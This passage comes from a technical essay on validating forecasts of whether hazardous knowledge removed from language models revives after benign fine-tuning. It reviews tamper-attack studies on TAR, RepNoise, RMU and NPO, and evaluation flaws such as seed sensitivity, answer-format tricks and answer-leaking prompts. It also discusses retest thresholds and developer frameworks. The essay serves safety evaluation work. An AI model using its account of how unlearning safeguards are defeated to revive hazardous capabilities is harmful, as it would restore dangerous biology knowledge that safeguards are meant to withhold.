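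Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. After sixty clean runs, the risk could still be almost 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs. A developer who wants to keep the total risk of twenty runs at 5% needs a bound of 0.26% per run, which takes about 1,150 clean runs.

The bound is weaker if the runs' results are correlated. Suppose the 60 runs come from six edited models, each trained on ten datasets. Dividing the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ roughly corrects for the correlation, where $m$ is the number of runs per model (here, 10) and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same model.

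| Correlation within a model | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

With no crossings, the laboratory can't estimate this correlation directly. It can get some idea of it by checking whether small rises in the scores tend to occur together in the same model.

TAR (tamper attack resistance) is an unlearning method designed to survive fine-tuning, and its developers tested it against 28 "adversaries". In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that 20 of the 28 biology tests used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings. Developers can learn much more from such tests about that dataset than about others.

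### Results that change with small details

Qi and colleagues reran some of the TAR tests with different random seeds. These tests train on hazardous-domain text, so they are harsher than benign training. In the original paper, two of the three tests left the WMDP biology score near chance, and the third restored it only partly. With five seeds per test, the best run of each test exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before the removal. Another method, RepNoise, also failed on some seeds. Its original test had no randomness because the code always presented the examples in the same order.

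If an attacker revives the capability in one of five tries, a claim of security fails, because the attacker can keep trying. When testing a forecast about benign training, the laboratory should count all five runs instead of picking the worst. If the capability crosses the revival threshold in one of five seeds, that is roughly what a 20% forecast predicts. A laboratory that runs each combination once can still score the probabilities, but it would need to repeat a sample of the runs to distinguish a wrong forecast from chance.

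Qi and colleagues also found that recovery became more consistent when they switched from the developers' own code to a widely used training library, keeping the same nominal settings. So a forecast should name the training code along with the recipe.

Test results also depended on how the questions were asked and how the answers were read. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP biology in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and took the answers from its free text, it scored above 45%. The removal had looked complete partly because the standard test didn't check the part of the output where the model now gave its answer. A later version of TAR didn't have this flaw, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

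Qi and colleagues advise developers to claim only what they have tested, and compare this to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A validated forecast should have a similar label, listing the model sizes, removal methods, kinds of data and lengths of training that the study covered.

### Tests that supply the answers

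A relearning test can teach a model the answers. To check for this, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never learned about the authors before the fine-tuning and knowing about one author shouldn't help with another.

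This seems to conflict with the result from Yoon and colleagues, whose control model had never learned the forgotten names and produced none of them. The question format probably explains the difference. A model choosing among four options can learn patterns in how the wrong options were written, but a model that must write the name gets no such help from the question. Without a control, a laboratory would have counted Phi-1.5's gain as revival.

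Prompts can also contain answers. Some tests search for a string of text that recovers the removed knowledge from an unlearned model. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Recording the right letter for 55% of the roughly 1,300 WMDP biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain that many answers. A string they optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a string can leak answers, but because the experiment started from a model that had memorised them, it doesn't show how much of the gain in earlier tests came from leaks.

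The scoring method can change the conclusion even when nothing leaks. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored unlearned models to about their original accuracy when the researchers scored the answer letters. Recovery was weaker when they scored the wording of each option, particularly after NPO. They also measured how much prompting a model needed to give the right answer. Compared with the original model, RMU made written answers harder to obtain for biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make them easier. A laboratory that used only one scoring method could rank the two removal methods in the wrong order for its users.

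Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test adds, and report results for several formats side by side. For a forecasting study, this means choosing the formats in advance and making a forecast for each. The clinic's staff will ask questions in sentences, so a forecast that is accurate only for letter answers would not cover how they use the model.

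### Whether one stress test can replace many

Hundreds of training runs take a lot of compute, so a laboratory might hope to replace most of them with one harsh test. Che, Casper and colleagues studied how far results on one test carry over to others in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied 11 stress tests to 65 models from which they or others had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. Some tests changed only the prompt, and others changed the model's activations or weights.

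Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the results, so a model that did badly on one test often did badly on related ones. Combining tests that alter the model with tests that alter only the prompt improved predictions of a model's worst result on prompts, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

Benign training on Wikipedia text behaved more like some of the prompt-based tests than like training on biology papers. A harsh test on biology text may therefore rank models differently from an ordinary benign run, and a run on general text may be a poor substitute for one on medical notes. The choice of training data also mattered, on a smaller scale, for Tang and Khanna's edits, which survived training on harmless data but failed at once under training on the removed behaviour.

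The UK AI Security Institute supplied a further test that most of the researchers couldn't see. Correlations with it were weaker, although benign training was still somewhat informative. All 65 models came from the same Llama model, and most were successive checkpoints of eight removal runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. A stress test can help choose which models need a full set of benign runs, but these results don't justify skipping those runs.

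### Protection against datasets nobody tested

The closest thing to a test on new benign data comes from a removal method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, tried to make an edit that later training would leave alone. They add a penalty to the unlearning loss, computed on one harmless dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \ell(w \circ \theta;\, D)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2$$

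Here $\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is its loss on the harmless data, and $w$ is a dummy factor, fixed at 1, that rescales the model's output. If the gradient is zero, rescaling the output slightly wouldn't improve the harmless predictions. This is meant to make later training on $D$, or on other harmless data, less likely to disturb the edit.

Wang and colleagues used school mathematics problems as $D$ when removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. They then trained the edited models on those problems and on five datasets not used in the removal: news topics, film reviews, pronoun puzzles, logical inference and paraphrases. The table shows their results converted to accuracy on WMDP biology, averaged over three points in each training run.

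| Model | Before training | After mathematics | After the five unseen datasets (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 63% | 63% |
| RMU | 32% | 59% | 58% |
| RMU with the penalty | 32% | 36% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 53% |
| NPO with the penalty | 44% | 43% | 43% |

The protection was as strong on the unseen datasets as on the one used in the removal. With RMU, the penalty lowered the average recovery fraction on unseen data from about 0.81 to about 0.09. The penalty may work by keeping later training from reversing the removal's changes to the weights. After NPO without the penalty, later training partly reversed those changes, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two directions. With the penalty, the cosine was 0.09, so the directions were nearly perpendicular.

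The plain RMU result is alarming in itself, because film reviews and pronoun puzzles contain no virology. MUSE's news task gave a similar result. After NPO, the model scored 2.5 on reciting the removed articles. Training on the pronoun puzzles raised that score to 57.3, close to the 58.4 measured before the removal. The model with the penalty stayed at zero.

When Wang and colleagues computed the penalty on three datasets instead of mathematics alone, protection was slightly worse for RMU and clearly worse for NPO. They suspect that satisfying several datasets at once makes the optimisation harder. Prediction doesn't involve this conflict, so the result is no reason to validate a forecast on fewer datasets.

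It is less clear how far the result extends. The five unseen datasets were new to the method, but they are standard English exercises and, like the mathematics data, have no connection to biology. The penalty gave less protection when the training data was closer to the hazard. After a short round of training on the forget set, the RMU model reached 46% with the penalty, compared with 64% without it. Medical notes are probably closer to the hazard than film reviews but less close than the forget set, and nobody has measured how close. Averaging over three points in the run could also hide a brief peak above a safety threshold.

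### Data and methods that don't exist yet

Holding out families tests how accurate a forecast is on families like those in the study. Future customers may upload data unlike any in the study, such as transcripts of AI agents at work, and future removal methods may fail in new ways. No split of the existing runs can directly measure the forecast's accuracy in these cases.

The test closest to real use is a split by date, in which the laboratory fits its predictor on removal methods and datasets published before a cutoff and scores it on later ones. If the Brier score gets much worse from one year to the next, the forecast will probably lose accuracy at a similar rate after deployment. The laboratory can also record the range of every measurement in the study. When a new dataset has a higher gradient alignment than any of the 480 runs, the formula will still produce a probability, but the developer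 should ignore it and test the model.

Once a score is known to predict durability, developers will choose removal methods that do well on it, which can also make a validated forecast unreliable. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, making J-Access a training target improved the score from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better) but raised the share of facts that revived from 28% to 39%. If a forecast was validated only on removals done without regard to the score, it may therefore fail once developers optimise for the score, and the laboratory would have to validate it again.

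Hazardous knowledge may also behave differently from chess or Roman law. A final check on WMDP, whose questions are public and only indirectly dangerous, would show whether forecasts based on these stand-ins hold for that benchmark. Each benign training run the developer tests after deployment adds another scored forecast. The developer should also test a random sample of the runs it forecasts to be low-risk, because it might not otherwise discover that its 1% forecasts should have been 5%.

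### Deciding when to retest

A forecast is useful if it changes what the developer does. Let $C$ be the cost of retesting the model after a training run and $L$ the loss if a revival goes unnoticed. Skipping the test has an expected cost of $pL$, so the developer should retest when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If the test catches only a share $s$ of revivals, the threshold rises to $C/(sL)$. A weak test is therefore worth running in fewer cases, though improving it is usually better.

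Suppose that a full evaluation with human experts costs \$100,000 and a missed revival costs \$1 million. The threshold for testing a run is then a 10% chance of revival. In the invented table of 100 runs, the developer would test the 40 runs rated at 20% or 60%, which would cost \$4 million, and miss three revivals among the other 60, which would cost \$3 million. The total would be \$7 million, compared with \$10 million for testing every run and \$15 million for testing none.

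If a miss costs \$5 million, the threshold falls to 2%. A calibrated forecaster then tests every run, at a cost of \$10 million. The forecaster that assigns 1% to the safest 60 runs skips them, spends \$4 million testing the others and loses \$15 million to three missed revivals. Its total is \$19 million, nearly twice the calibrated forecaster's, even though their Brier scores are almost the same.

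For hazardous biology, a miss could cause a far larger loss than any of these figures, which would lower the threshold. An automated multiple-choice test might cost \$100. If a miss would lose \$5 million, the test is worth running whenever the risk exceeds 0.002%, which in practice means after every training run. The forecast matters more for expensive evaluations, such as expert interviews or long simulated tasks, and for a provider with thousands of customer jobs. A publisher of open weights should use a larger $L$ than a company that can withdraw its model, because the publisher can't undo a release.

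### What current frameworks and rules require

Developers' public frameworks leave much of this decision to judgement. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs, and that it would use automated evaluations to test more frequently. It also committed to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerged. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so its testing rules may have changed.

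Anthropic relies partly on regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to publish one every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps these reports and sets a goal of having independent outsiders review them. Regular reports can catch slow drift over many small updates. They are less suited to catching a single fine-tune that revives a capability the week after a report appears, unless the company also tests that model before release.

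The European Union's compute threshold for modified models is a poor guide to when a model needs another test, because far less training has revived removed knowledge in experiments. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, like the ones O'Brien and colleagues built, that would mean training on more than 180 billion tokens. Two passes over 40,000 clinic notes might total 50 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the original training.

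The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which covers the most capable models, asks developers to update their risk documentation when further training materially changes a model's capabilities. But a developer may not know about such a change without testing for it.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May partly to meet the Code, treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but its chapter on assessing and mitigating risk doesn't specify how much or what kind of further training would trigger a new test. It does require a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. A developer that has removed a capability could include among these conditions any further training for which the forecast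 exceeds $C/L$.
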